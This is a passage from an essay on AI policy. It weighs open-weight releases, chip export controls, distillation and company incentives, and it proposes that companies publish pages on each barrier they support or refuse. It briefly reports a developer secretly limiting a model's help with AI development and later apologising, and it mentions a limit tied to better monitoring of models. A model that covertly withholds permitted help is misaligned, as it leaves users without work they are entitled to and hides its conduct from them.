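Companies that gain from open release or chip sales have the opposite temptation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because its spies could easily steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He was partly right, since capable states might steal them. But anyone can download published weights, including criminals who could never have stolen them, so a barrier that fails against spies can still be worth having.

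Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data secret. The two choices are consistent, because keeping the data secret protects Meta's business and releasing the weights attracted users. But they show that Meta considers imperfect secrecy worthwhile when Meta itself benefits. It would be unlikely to publish the data just because a spy might get it anyway.

The French developer Mistral has a better argument for open weights. It told Axios that having a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This objection is about who holds power, so it would apply even to a barrier that never leaked.

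Nvidia's Jensen Huang complains that chip controls push China to build its own chips. Another common complaint is that smugglers defeat the controls, but a country that could easily smuggle all the chips it wanted would have less need to build its own. The complaints could both be partly true, because enough chips might get through to keep Chinese developers close behind while the uncertain supply leads Beijing to spend more on factories. To make that case, Nvidia would have to estimate how much of China's spending the controls caused.

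Supporters of restrictions can make the opposite mistake and treat every leak as a reason for more restrictions. Anthropic wrote in February that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as evidence that export controls do not work, when much of that progress comes from distilling American models. That may be true, but no result could count against the controls if slow progress shows that they work and fast progress shows only that they need reinforcing. Anthropic should say in advance what result would count against them. For example, it could agree that the controls had largely failed if Chinese developers lost both rented chips and access to Claude for a year and did not fall further behind.

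Anthropic has a financial reason to judge these barriers leniently. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and defences against distillation protect its own product, while Anthropic would bear most of the cost of a lone pause itself. That explains why it might favour some barriers over others, but it does not justify the preference, because Nvidia's losses count as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic's own losses would matter more only if a company that bore the cost alone would lose its place to less careful rivals, and the remedy then is a rule that binds them all. But Anthropic does not always side with its own interest. It says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although such a ban would remove some of its cheapest competitors. When it secretly limited Fable 5's help with AI development, it later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it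 had "made the wrong tradeoff".

### What a company should state

Outsiders could check most of these defences if a company published a page about each leaky barrier that it builds, lobbies for or refuses. The page should state:

- Whom the barrier delays, with separate entries for casual misusers, criminal groups, rival companies and states. A company that rejects a pause should say which rival would catch up.
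- How much time it expects to gain against each of them, and when it expects a substitute to arrive.
- Who will use the time, and for what. OpenAI's account of its August pause is a good model. Its paper on what it calls a "defender's window" in computer security (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*) also names work for the time, such as repairing weak access controls and paying for neglected maintenance.
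- What the barrier costs and who pays, including customers whose harmless requests it blocks and companies that lose sales.
- What would lead the company to remove the barrier, and what would lead it to admit that the barrier had failed. Pachocki's limit has a condition of the first kind, because developers could cross it once they had a better way to monitor their models.
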